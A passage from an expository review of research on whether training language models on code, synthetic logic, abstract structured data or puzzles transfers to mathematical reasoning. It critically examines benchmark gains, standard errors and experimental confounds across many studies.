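| | Easier mathematics, harder code | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

The rise from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME is an increase from three correct answers to six, or about 1.1 standard errors. The gains on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench are each less than half a standard error. With the larger model, the opposite changes to the training set raised the 2025 AIME score by the same amount. The new set did at least as well as the original on every test, but the differences are too small to confirm the influence scores.

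The experiment also provides little evidence about transfer from code to mathematics, because it changed both parts of the training set at once. Harder mathematics could account for all the improvement in mathematics. According to the scores, hard programming problems had more influence on mathematics than easy ones, so easier code should have made the mathematics results worse. Changing only the code would test that prediction.

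Kou and colleagues also calculated the influence of individual tokens in the solutions. In the mathematics solutions, the most influential tokens were often words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore". In the programming solutions, they were mostly headings, code markers and function definitions. This difference may suggest that the two domains don't share a method of reasoning, but the researchers looked at only the 100 most influential examples for each domain, and the solutions differ so much in form that some contrast was inevitable.

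## Training on structured data that contains no mathematics

Most of the influential code in Ruis and colleagues' rankings did some arithmetic or geometry, so it may have helped through its mathematical content or its structure. To separate these explanations, researchers train models on data that is structured like a program or a proof but contains no mathematics.

The strongest form of the hypothesis is that reasoning rests on a few general habits. A solver has to track a changing state, such as the number of rolls left in a bakery. It has to work inside nested parts, such as a case within a proof, and return to the right place afterwards. It also has to apply rules in the right order. Next-token prediction rewards these habits whenever the next token depends on them. In the string ( [ ] ), for example, a model can predict the last bracket only by tracking which brackets are still open.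 Any data that requires these habits, whether code, logic, music or the output of an arbitrary rule, should therefore teach them, and the model should carry them over to mathematics.

If the structure in non-mathematical data helps with mathematical reasoning, a model trained on mathematics and structured data should score higher than one trained on the same amount of mathematics and an equal amount of ordinary text. Scrambling the structured data should remove the gain, renaming its symbols should not, and different sources should work about equally well. Nobody expects such data to be sufficient by itself, since a model trained only on brackets would not learn what a number is.

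A gain can also be temporary. If the model trained on structured data leads after a billion tokens of mathematics but the other model catches up after ten billion, the structured data only made learning faster. If the lead persists however long training continues, the structured data improved the model's final ability.

### Changing the structure and meaning of code

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) damaged code in controlled ways to find out which of its properties help models reason. They built two fine-tuning sets of 120,000 requests with answers, one in prose and one in code. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the code answers, split equally among ten programming languages. They made 13 altered versions of the code set. The examples in the table come from a short program that deletes the vowels from a word.

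| Altered property | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Remove all spaces and line breaks | |
| | Rewrite as pseudocode | "IF not vowel THEN append" |
| | Rewrite as a flowchart | "Read char", then "Vowel?" |
| | Translate into an invented language | "glorf add" |
| | Rewrite as numbered steps in English | "Append '.' before consonants" |
| Meaning | Rename the variables | "char" becomes "var_4" |
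| | Replace keywords with nonsense, or with foreign words | "for" becomes "para" |
| | Remove the comments, or swap them within or between programs | "Read input" becomes "Walking" |
| | Improve the comments, or make them misleading | "Code may summon aliens" |

They fine-tuned models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each version. The mathematics tests were GSM8K, a Korean and English collection called HRM8K, simple arithmetic, and the mathematical parts of MMLU.

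Fine-tuning on code, alone or in equal parts with prose, gave the best result on 86% of the mathematics and code-understanding tests. Chance would give about 50%, because two of the four options included code and the other two were prose alone and no fine-tuning. Nearly every alteration to the code lowered scores. On mathematics, changes to structure lowered scores more than changes to meaning, as the hypothesis predicts, and the difference was clearer in larger models. Models fine-tuned on programs with misleading comments or nonsense keywords often scored nearly as well as those fine-tuned on intact programs.

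The individual changes fit the hypothesis less well. Pseudocode and flowcharts count as changes to structure, yet models trained on them often matched or beat models trained on the original code on tasks other than code generation. Models trained on the numbered English steps generally did worst, although the steps kept every operation in its original order. If code teaches models the habit of following a procedure, those steps should have taught it too. The division into structure and meaning is also debatable. The invented language and the nonsense keywords both keep a program's control flow and replace its words, but Waheed and colleagues class the invented language as a change to structure and the nonsense keywords as a change to meaning.

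The choice of programming language made a small difference. Java and Rust, which require programmers to spell out more detail, often ranked near the top on mathematics, while Python and other scripting languages did worse. Waheed and colleagues suggest that the extra structural detail helps.

The altered versions answer the same requests, so they contain roughly the same mathematics. The prose and code sets use different requests, so their mathematical content is not matched in this way, and Waheed and colleagues describe no filter for mathematics in either set. Every model had also finished pretraining, with whatever mathematics that included, before it saw these examples. The advantage of code over prose may therefore come from eliciting abilities the models learned in pretraining, and the harm from removing every space may come from teaching a model to write badly.

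### Synthetic logic

Programs can generate logical exercises in unlimited numbers, with no risk that mathematics has slipped in from the web. Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *LIME*, built three such tasks around the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, abduction and induction. Each example has three parts:

- a rule, such as A \* A + B = C
- a case, which lists what to substitute: A is a, B is b, and C is d+e
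- a result, the string after substitution: a \* a + b = d+e.

In the deduction task, the model receives the rule and the case and must write the result. In abduction it must recover the case, and in induction it must recover the rule. The strings look like algebra but mean nothing, and the symbols change from one example to the next, so the model cannot memorise facts about them.

The models did this training for two hours on one graphics processor before a much longer run on formal proofs. On IsarStep, where a model must supply a missing intermediate statement in a proof, the share of exact matches rose from 20.4% to 26.9% with a mixture of abduction, deduction and induction tasks. Abduction alone reached 26.7%, deduction 24.7% and induction 23.9%. On LeanStep, a similar test for another proof language, the score rose from 15.5% to 29.8%.

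Both models trained on the same proofs, so the amount of mathematics was equal. The synthetic training probably gave more than a faster start, because on IsarStep the proof training was ten times as long, and Wu and colleagues tested each model at the checkpoint that performed best on held-out proofs. But the comparison model started from random parameters with no earlier training on text, whereas a modern language model has already been trained on substitution in a great deal of code and prose. Formal proof steps also consist largely of substituting terms into rules, so the synthetic tasks trained the tested skill quite directly.

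*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to large pretrained models. Their program builds a proof of one to eight steps from about 50 rules of deduction, then turns each formula into English using varied templates and random words from a vocabulary of about 100,000. The resulting facts are often strange or false, so the model has to rely on the form of the argument. Each proof comes with up to 20 distracting statements. Some of these supply only one of the two conditions a rule requires, to teach the model to recognize when a conclusion doesn't follow.

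After training on the logic corpus, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gained up to 30 points on logic tests and up to 10 points on mathematics and programming tests. The 10-point gain is the largest on any single mathematics or programming test, so the typical gain in mathematics may be much smaller. The corpus produced larger gains overall than three earlier logic corpora with fewer rules or smaller vocabularies, which suggests that variety in the logic matters.

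The trained and untrained versions of Llama shared the same pretraining, so again neither had an advantage in mathematics data. But Llama had been pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and training it to write out complete deductions could easily have elicited mathematical ability that it already had. Giving the same training to a model with little mathematics in its pretraining would help to show whether the training creates new ability or elicits existing ability. Researchers also use logic puzzles in reinforcement learning.

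### Abstract data before pretraining

Training a model on abstract data before any other data, a stage researchers call pre-pretraining, avoids the problem of elicitation because the model has not yet learned any mathematics to draw out. The abstract data has its own symbols, so researchers usually keep the model's internal layers afterwards and replace the parts tied to particular tokens.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested arithmetic directly by training two-layer models on the output of simple algorithms, then on additions. One algorithm, Set, copies a sequence without the duplicates. Another is a cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Reversed addition writes the units first, so carries move in the direction of reading. The scores are percentages of correct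 digits, averaged over ten random starts.

| First stage | Addition | Reversed addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 76.4 |
| Set | 53.4 | 44.6 |
| Set, keeping only the attention layers | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| Cellular automaton | 69.6 | 91.0 |

All the models trained on the same amount of arithmetic, and the automaton raised both scores. Carrying a digit also follows a local rule, from one position to the next, which may explain the large gain on reversed addition. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the sequences of the best algorithm for each task, performance fell to the baseline, so the gains depended on structure.

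But the results show that the type of structured data matters. Training on Set lowered accuracy on reversed addition by 32 points, and it improved ordinary addition only when the researchers kept what some layers had learned and discarded the rest. Models learn different skills from different algorithms, and some of what they learn interferes with other tasks.

The next experiment used larger models and 1.6 billion tokens of generated mathematics questions from the DeepMind-Math dataset. A model trained first on 10.4 million abstract tokens reached the usual loss with 86% of the mathematics data, so each abstract token replaced about 21 tokens of mathematics. This 14% saving was smaller than the savings for code (33%) and English web text (45%), although Jiang and colleagues had expected code and mathematics to be especially well suited to the method. The mathematics run was also the longest,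 so an early advantage had more time to fade. All these savings measure how much faster a model reached a given loss. The later tests of the trained models covered language, programming and common sense.

The clearest result on GSM8K comes from Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. Their automaton is a 12-by-12 grid in which each cell has one of ten states, and a small neural network with random parameters sets the update rule. Every sequence uses a new network, so a model can predict the grid only by working out the rule from earlier steps. They excluded repetitive patterns by keeping only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink to half their size.

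Researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 164 million automaton tokens, then on 4 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, and then fine-tuned it on the GSM8K training problems. Other models skipped the first stage or replaced the automaton tokens with the same number of tokens of brackets or ordinary web text. All the models received the same mathematics data. The automaton stage lowered perplexity on mathematical and programming text by 4–5%, and models trained with it reached the baseline's final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast, counting the automaton tokens.

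On GSM8K, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, a generous measure, rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Lee and colleagues report that the gain is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but it amounts to about 17 problems, less than one standard error if the two scores are independent.

The result also doesn't show that the automaton stage improves final ability. The model trained on only 2.5 tokens of mathematics per parameter, far below the roughly 20 that researchers consider compute-efficient. It was still learning quickly when training stopped, so the automaton stage may have given it only an early advantage.

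### A head start or a lasting gain

Some of that lead may come from a poor baseline. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the automaton experiments on English web text and found a similar 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then gave the numbers that represent each token much smaller random starting values. With this change, the model without automaton training improved by 9.0% and became indistinguishable from the model with it. They did not repeat the run on mathematics.

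With a well-chosen start, abstract data still helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of English, but the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion. When Stern and colleagues held total computation constant, using part of it on brackets or automata never gave a lower loss than using all of it on English, even if that meant repeating the same text. Once English training began, models also lost much of what they had learned in the first stage, whether from code or from abstract data. Mixing the same material in throughout training prevented this.

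In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small models first on a wider range of sources, including piano music, artificial grammars, cellular automata and protein sequences, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. With the best of these sources, the models reached the baseline's final loss using about 60% of the usual number of tokens, even counting the structured data. But training first on English Wikipedia lowered the loss much further, and only Wikipedia clearly improved scores on language tests. Even random numbers, which have no structure to learn, lowered the loss slightly. The results suggest that training first on structured data can speed up language learning, but the study did not test mathematics, so it provides no evidence about problem solving.

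Two larger experiments found more lasting benefits. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), Cheng, Aletras and Valentino trained a model with 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of formal deductions, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. It averaged 87.4% on 17 simple tasks, such as manipulating strings and changing word forms, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on the web pages. A ten-point lead after so much web text is probably more than a head start. But the choice of tasks favoured the method, because the researchers kept only those on which at least one model first trained on symbolic data reached 80%. This would exclude any task that only the web-trained model had mastered. Perplexity differed by just 1%, and the tasks did not include mathematical problems.

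Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and continued training for 100 billion tokens at the 3-billion size. Training first on about a billion tokens of interleaved brackets raised the average score on ten tests of reading, science and common sense by roughly one point, and the gain lasted to the end of training. Training first on the same amount of ordinary text had almost no effect. Like the earlier researchers, they did not vary the starting values that had mattered so much in Stern and colleagues' experiments, and they ran most settings only once.

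The tasks that helped all require a model to find a particular earlier item, such as the bracket that matches the current one. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to better retrieval over long distances. Set, which only requires a record of the symbols seen so far, lowered the average by 7.2 points. Jiang and colleagues had found Set among the most useful algorithms for English and code, but they used a few million tokens of it rather than a billion. The longer training may explain why Set did harm here.

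Retrieval could help with word problems, where a solver has to go back for a quantity given several sentences earlier, but none of the ten tests was mathematical. Yamaguchi and colleagues also varied the amount of mathematics in the pretraining data. If models learn the same thing from mathematical text as from brackets, more mathematical text should make the brackets redundant. Raising its share from 1.3% to 17% left the gain from brackets almost unchanged, at 2.0 points compared with 1.9. When the pretraining data contained only code and mathematics, with no web text, the gain fell to 0.2 points. Models may already learn from code and mathematics together what they would learn from brackets, or a model trained on so little ordinary English may be unable to show the benefit on tests written in English.

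## Reinforcement learning on logic, science and code, tested on mathematics

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers comes late in training, when the model has usually read billions of tokens of mathematics, whereas pre-pretraining on abstract data comes before the model knows any. To look for transfer at this late stage, several groups have tested a model on mathematics, rewarded it only for solving problems of another kind, such as logic puzzles or science questions, and then tested it on mathematics again. The mathematics score usually rises, in one experiment by about 20 points. Training on mathematics improves scores on logic puzzles much less.

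### How the model learns from its own attempts

Most of these studies use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper, or a close relative of it. Each of the model's attempts at a problem earns a reward r, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO scores it against the whole group of attempts at that problem:

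A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to its score, and a clipping rule discourages large changes in a single step. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

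Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model already finds occasionally, so critics suspect that it draws out earlier learning rather than adding to it. It also rewards presentation, because an answer that the checking program cannot find gets no reward. A model that rambles or stops too early soon learns to finish its reasoning and state a result, which raises its scores on any test, whatever the training problems were about.

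### A knights-and-knaves puzzle

Many researchers train models on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The puzzles involve no arithmetic, and a program can generate as many as needed, each with a single solution. In an example from *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

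Suppose Zoey is a knight. Then Zoey's statement is true, so Oliver is a knave. Oliver's statement is that Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. Both sides are false, and an "if and only if" statement is true when its two sides agree, so Oliver has told the truth, which a knave cannot do. Zoey must therefore be a knave. Zoey's statement is then false, so Oliver is a knight, and Oliver's statement is true, as it should be. Many mathematical proofs also follow an assumption to a contradiction and then turn to the other case.

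Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an open Alibaba model, on fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles, each with three to seven islanders. Its accuracy on such puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. In relative terms, its score rose by 125% on the AIME exams of 2021–2024 and by 38% on the AMC, an easier American competition. The relative figure makes the AIME gain look large. A rise from 4% to 9%, for example, would be a 125% increase but only six more correct answers out of 120.

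The model's answers also grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and it began to check its steps and try alternatives. Xie and colleagues conclude that it developed abstract ways of solving problems. The longer answers could be a simpler explanation for part of the gain, although the team also trained a model whose answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. They did not train a model on unrelated problems for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the gain came from logic in particular.

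### Four kinds of problem, one model

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *When Domains Interact*. They used GRPO to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains: mathematics, multiple-choice science questions, knights-and-knaves puzzles ("logic"), and a mixture of other puzzles. They then tested each copy in every domain. The science test was GPQA, which consists of graduate-level questions with four options each. The table gives accuracy at the first and last steps of training.

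| Trained on | MATH500 | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Training on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles raised MATH500 scores by 18 to 26 points, and each gain was about six standard errors or more. The gains from science, logic and puzzles were 71% to 94% as large as the gain from mathematics. But logic and puzzle scores rose mainly after training on the same domain. Training on logic raised the logic score by 77 points, while training on the other domains raised it by 4 to 13.

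Yang and colleagues hypothesize that Qwen3-4B-Base was pretrained on a lot of mathematics, so rewards in any domain can bring out its mathematical ability, but that logic and puzzles were rarer in pretraining, so the model has to learn them directly. They acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of pretraining data from other possible causes.

The science scores point to one of those causes, because every copy started at about 10% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. The untrained model must often have failed to give a valid answer. The copies trained on mathematics and logic finished at 19.6% and 21.5%, still below guessing, so their gains may reflect better-formed answers rather than better science. The same fault probably lowered the starting scores on MATH500. A run that rewarded the model only for stating an answer in the right form would show how much of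 the 18 to 26 point gains comes from presentation.

Test conditions also matter. The model trained only on mathematics scores 66.3% in mathematics in the table, but 82.8% in the same paper's later experiments. Differences in prompting or answer checking may explain this gap, which is almost as large as the gains from transfer.

The later experiments ask whether other domains add anything once the model has also trained on mathematics.

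| Order of training | Mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 82.8 |
| Logic, then mathematics | 82.9 |
| Mathematics, then logic | 82.2 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 |
| Puzzles, then mathematics | 79.7 |
| Mathematics, then puzzles | 78.8 |

Logic training alone raised the MATH500 score by 24 points, but adding it to mathematics training gave no improvement over mathematics alone, even though the combined run was longer. Training on science before mathematics lowered the score by 5 points. The best three-domain sequence (logic, then mathematics, then science) reached 84.0%, about half a standard error above mathematics alone. If logic taught the model a skill that mathematics problems don't teach, combining the two should have produced a higher score than mathematics alone. The results suggest that both kinds of training gave the model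 much the same benefit.

Puzzles produced the smallest gain in mathematics, and faulty data may be part of the reason. Yang and colleagues took their puzzles from Enigmata, a collection of 36 puzzle types. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 3,070 of the 6,024 boards Enigmata's program generated for one sliding puzzle were unsolvable. It also reports that the checker for magic squares rejected almost half of its own reference answers, so a model trained on those puzzles would sometimes get no reward for a correct solution.

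### Larger puzzle collections

In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) wrote programs to generate and check a wide range of puzzles, then trained two base models on the puzzles. The smaller model was trained on 16,000 puzzles and the larger on 33,000 harder ones. The table also includes Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.3 | 64.6 |
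| After puzzle training | 10.0 | 71.8 |
| Alibaba's tuned version | 6.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 4.5 | 68.6 |
| After puzzle training | 19.6 | 82.0 |
| Alibaba's tuned version | 10.0 | 82.2 |

Puzzle training improved both models on both tests, but on MATH500 it did no better than Alibaba's ordinary tuning, and with the smaller model it did worse. Much of the MATH500 gain may therefore be what any competent training would give a base model. The AIME gains are harder to explain this way, since the puzzle-trained models beat the tuned versions by 4 and 10 points, but the exam is so short that these differences amount to only about one and three problems.

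At least six of the 35 puzzle types also involve arithmetic, including cryptarithms, in which letters stand for the digits of a sum, and grids whose rows and columns must reach given totals. Knights-and-knaves puzzles are a cleaner test because they require no arithmetic, and Yang and colleagues found a large gain with them.

Liu and colleagues then mixed puzzles with mathematics. After the same number of training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on equal numbers of both did about as well in mathematics as one trained on mathematics alone, although it had seen fewer mathematics problems. In a larger run, they added 17,000 puzzles to a set of mathematics and programming problems, again without adding steps. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 35.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 34.5% without the puzzles, a difference of less than half a problem. Puzzles could replace some of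 the mathematics training without visibly lowering scores. This may be because puzzles and mathematics share a skill, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or because the replaced training would have improved scores little by then.

*Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stronger model, ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking, which has 200 billion parameters. It repeated the model's reinforcement learning with 20,000 puzzles added to the usual problems. The score rose from 86.7% to 87.5% on AIME 2024 and from 74.0% to 75.9% on AIME 2025. The paper calls this "almost like a 'free lunch'", but the gains are about a quarter of a problem for 2024 and half a problem for 2025, far too small to separate from chance.

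Chen and colleagues' better-known model, built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, improved from 16.6% to 60.6% on the 2024 AIME. Mathematics made up half of the data in both its fine-tuning and its reinforcement learning, so this gain is not evidence of transfer. Fine-tuning on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 had raised the score to 62.0% before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues say they saw no general benefit from the puzzles at this size.

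*SAT-RL* (2026) also starts from a strong model, Qwen3.5-9B, and trains it on logic problems. The model's accuracy on Enigmata's puzzles rose from 33.9% to 59.9%, but its score on the 2025 AIME rose only from 86.7% to 88.3%, or from 208 to 212 correct attempts out of 240. The large gains in mathematics have come from base models and lightly tuned ones. Strong reasoning models have less room to improve, but Seed1.5-Thinking gained only 2 of a possible 26 points on the 2025 AIME. Such models have already been trained extensively to write out and check solutions, and training on puzzles may add little else.

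### Code, science and tables

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, covering six domains. Its dataset, Guru, contains problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and simulation (predicting what a program will output), and questions about tables. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen2.5-32B-Base on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

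Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics, code and science improved readily when the model trained on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables needed their own data. This resembles Yang and colleagues' result, but both studies used models from the same family, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with unrelated models. Training on other domains also helped much less with the 2024 AIME than with MATH500 and the AMC. Cheng and colleagues conclude that advanced ability requires training on problems from the domain itself or on far more varied data.

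Liu and colleagues did raise AIME scores by training the same two base models on puzzles. They used at least five times as many problems as Cheng and colleagues and allowed up to 16,000 or 28,000 tokens per answer, compared with 8,000. Hard competition problems often need long working, so the shorter limit may have hidden some transfer.

In a separate comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter base model, one on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and the other on a harder selection. The copy trained on harder problems scored higher on MATH500 (78.6% compared with 75.8%) and on the 2024 AIME (21.7% compared with 15.8%), but lower on the HumanEval programming tasks (73.1% compared with 82.3%).

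Cheng and colleagues also trained a model, Guru-7B, on the whole Guru collection of 92,000 problems, of which 54,000 are mathematics. Liu and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter base model at 64.6% on MATH500 and 0.3% on the 2024 AIME. Guru-7B reached 77.3% and 17.5%. SimpleRL-Zoo, which another group trained from the same base on only 8,500 mathematics problems, scored 87.0% and 15.6% in Cheng and colleagues' tests. The two groups trained differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the 38,000 problems from other domains helped with mathematics.

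*Absolute Zero* (2025) goes furthest in training without mathematics problems. The model sets itself programming tasks and a Python interpreter checks its answers, so the developers supply no problems. They list the training data as "No data", which describes only the reinforcement learning. The models start from Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B-Coder and build on what those learned in pretraining. Some of the models the paper compares them with start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, so differences in scores reflect the starting model as well as the training.

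### Fine-tuning on long general text

Supervised fine-tuning late in training also transfers. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a team at the Chinese company ZTE fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-base on questions with answers written by much larger Qwen models. They divided the examples into mathematics, code and everything else, then took the 150,000 longest examples from the last group, which had no dedicated mathematics or code. The baseline in the table is Alibaba's released Qwen3-8B with its long "thinking" mode switched off.

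| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own (baseline) | 29.2 | 17.5 | 83.4 |
| Longest general text | 37.5 | 25.4 | 89.0 |
| Code | 33.3 | 25.8 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics | 42.5 | 29.2 | 90.3 |

Training on the general text produced higher scores than the baseline on every mathematics test and came within 1.3 points of training on the mathematics data on MATH500. The ZTE team suggests that long, logically ordered answers teach a model to sustain a chain of reasoning. Within the mathematics data, training on the longest examples raised the 2024 AIME score 9.6 points above the baseline, while training on the shortest lowered it below the baseline.

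The same model's score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, rose from 25.6% to 64.1%. The team warns that some of the general examples may resemble those puzzles and that it has not measured how much of the gain comes from leakage. The warning shows that "general" is a loose label for this data, though it does not concern AIME directly. The team classifies physics and chemistry separately from mathematics, so the general pool probably contains worked calculations.

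The baseline is a model Alibaba had already tuned, so the table compares two ways of tuning rather than performance before and after training. The result also depends on which examples are chosen. A model trained on a different selection of 150,000 examples from the same general pool scored 31.7% on the 2024 AIME, only 2.5 points above the baseline, although it reached 91.0% on MATH500.

### From mathematics to other domains

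In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues studied transfer in the opposite direction, from mathematics to other domains. They tested more than 20 open reasoning-tuned models on mathematics, science questions, programming, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics improved little in the other areas.

Huan and colleagues then trained models on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on prepared solutions, and reinforcement learning transferred better. They attribute the difference to who writes the solutions. In on-policy training, the model learns from its own attempts, which stay close to its usual output. In off-policy training, it imitates text from another source, which changes its internal representations and outputs far more, often at the expense of other abilities. On-policy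 training transferred better even when it used supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

The ZTE results partly fit this account. Fine-tuning on larger models' answers improved mathematics performance, but the model trained on long general text lost 6.5 points on an instruction-following test. Off-policy training can evidently transfer gains to mathematics while harming other abilities.

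### What the asymmetry implies

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, logic training added 24 points in mathematics, while mathematics training added 9 in logic. If reinforcement learning taught a general reasoning skill, practice on mathematics should help with knights and knaves puzzles about as much as the puzzles help with mathematics. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the model already had the mathematics and only needed practice in using it. This accounts for the difference, and for why logic training added nothing after mathematics training.

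Cheng and colleagues also gave models many attempts at each problem. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with Guru-7B, its trained version, at 64 attempts. This suggests that the training mostly increased how often the model produced solutions it could already find. The trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested, which fits that explanation less well.

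The choice of tests could also produce some of the asymmetry. Yang and colleagues drew their logic test from the same dataset as the training puzzles, so a model trained on logic had already trained on the same kind of puzzle. MATH500 came from a different source than the mathematics training problems, which makes the benefit of training on mathematics look smaller and the other domains look better. A logic test from an unrelated source would be fairer. To test whether mathematics in pretraining explains the asymmetry, researchers would have to give the same logic training to models pretrained on different amounts of mathematics.

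## The same reinforcement learning on models with different pretraining

Yang and colleagues suspect that puzzle training improves a model's mathematics only by bringing out what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers can test this by giving the same reinforcement learning to models with different pretraining. The models should improve by similar amounts if reinforcement learning supplies the ability, but by amounts that depend on their pretraining if it brings out what they already learned.

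The test can't fully separate the two explanations, because under either one a model can't learn from problems it never solves. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If pass@1 rises and pass@128 does not, the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve. A rise in pass@128 is better evidence of new ability, although the model might have solved the same problems before training if given a thousand attempts.

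The experiments that follow use mathematics problems for the reinforcement learning, so they test this explanation of the puzzle results only indirectly.

### Models trained from scratch on known mixtures

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on public data. Almost every mixture contained mathematical web pages, mathematical code, and one or more of three collections of solved problems. Language models had generated the two OpenMathInstruct collections from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, and the third collection from those of GSM8K only.

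| Collection | Solved problems | Form of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Code |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Code |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Prose |

Each collection has a recognisable layout, so the researchers could tell which one an answer resembled. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K training problems, mostly using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO.

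The 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections at first answered in a mixture of styles. Before finishing its first pass through the problems, it was answering almost entirely in the style of TinyGSM, and its accuracy rose fastest during this change. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. Models trained on other data mixtures also converged on a single style.

Reinforcement learning usually led models to favor their most accurate style, but not always. One model that had seen OpenMathInstruct1 four times in pretraining at first used its style for 62% of answers, compared with 28% for TinyGSM, but still switched to TinyGSM. A model with eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 started with similar proportions, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, yet it settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with a lower score. Model size also affected which style prevailed.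 The 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three collections came to prefer prose, which had been its rarest style.

Reinforcement learning also improved a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone, which had no other style to adopt, so choosing a style does not explain all of the improvement. When Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues penalised departures from the original model more heavily, some answers were still in prose after training, and final accuracy was about the same.

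They also tested the 1-billion-parameter models on the harder MATH500.

| Solved problems in pretraining | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| All three | 33.4 | 43.8 |

Reinforcement learning added between 4 and 10 points. Pretraining made a much larger difference, since the models whose pretraining included OpenMathInstruct2 started about 29 points ahead of the TinyGSM model and finished 34 points ahead. The gain from reinforcement learning was 5.6 points larger with all three collections than with TinyGSM alone, but that difference is only 1.6 standard errors, and the TinyGSM model gained most relative to its starting score. The experiment therefore clearly shows that pretraining determines the level a model reaches, but it is weaker evidence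 that pretraining determines how much reinforcement learning adds. Every pretraining mixture was largely mathematics, so the experiment can't show what the same reinforcement learning would do for a model pretrained on almost none.

### Random rewards

A more extreme version of the test removes the information from the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, on the same problems with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

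| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

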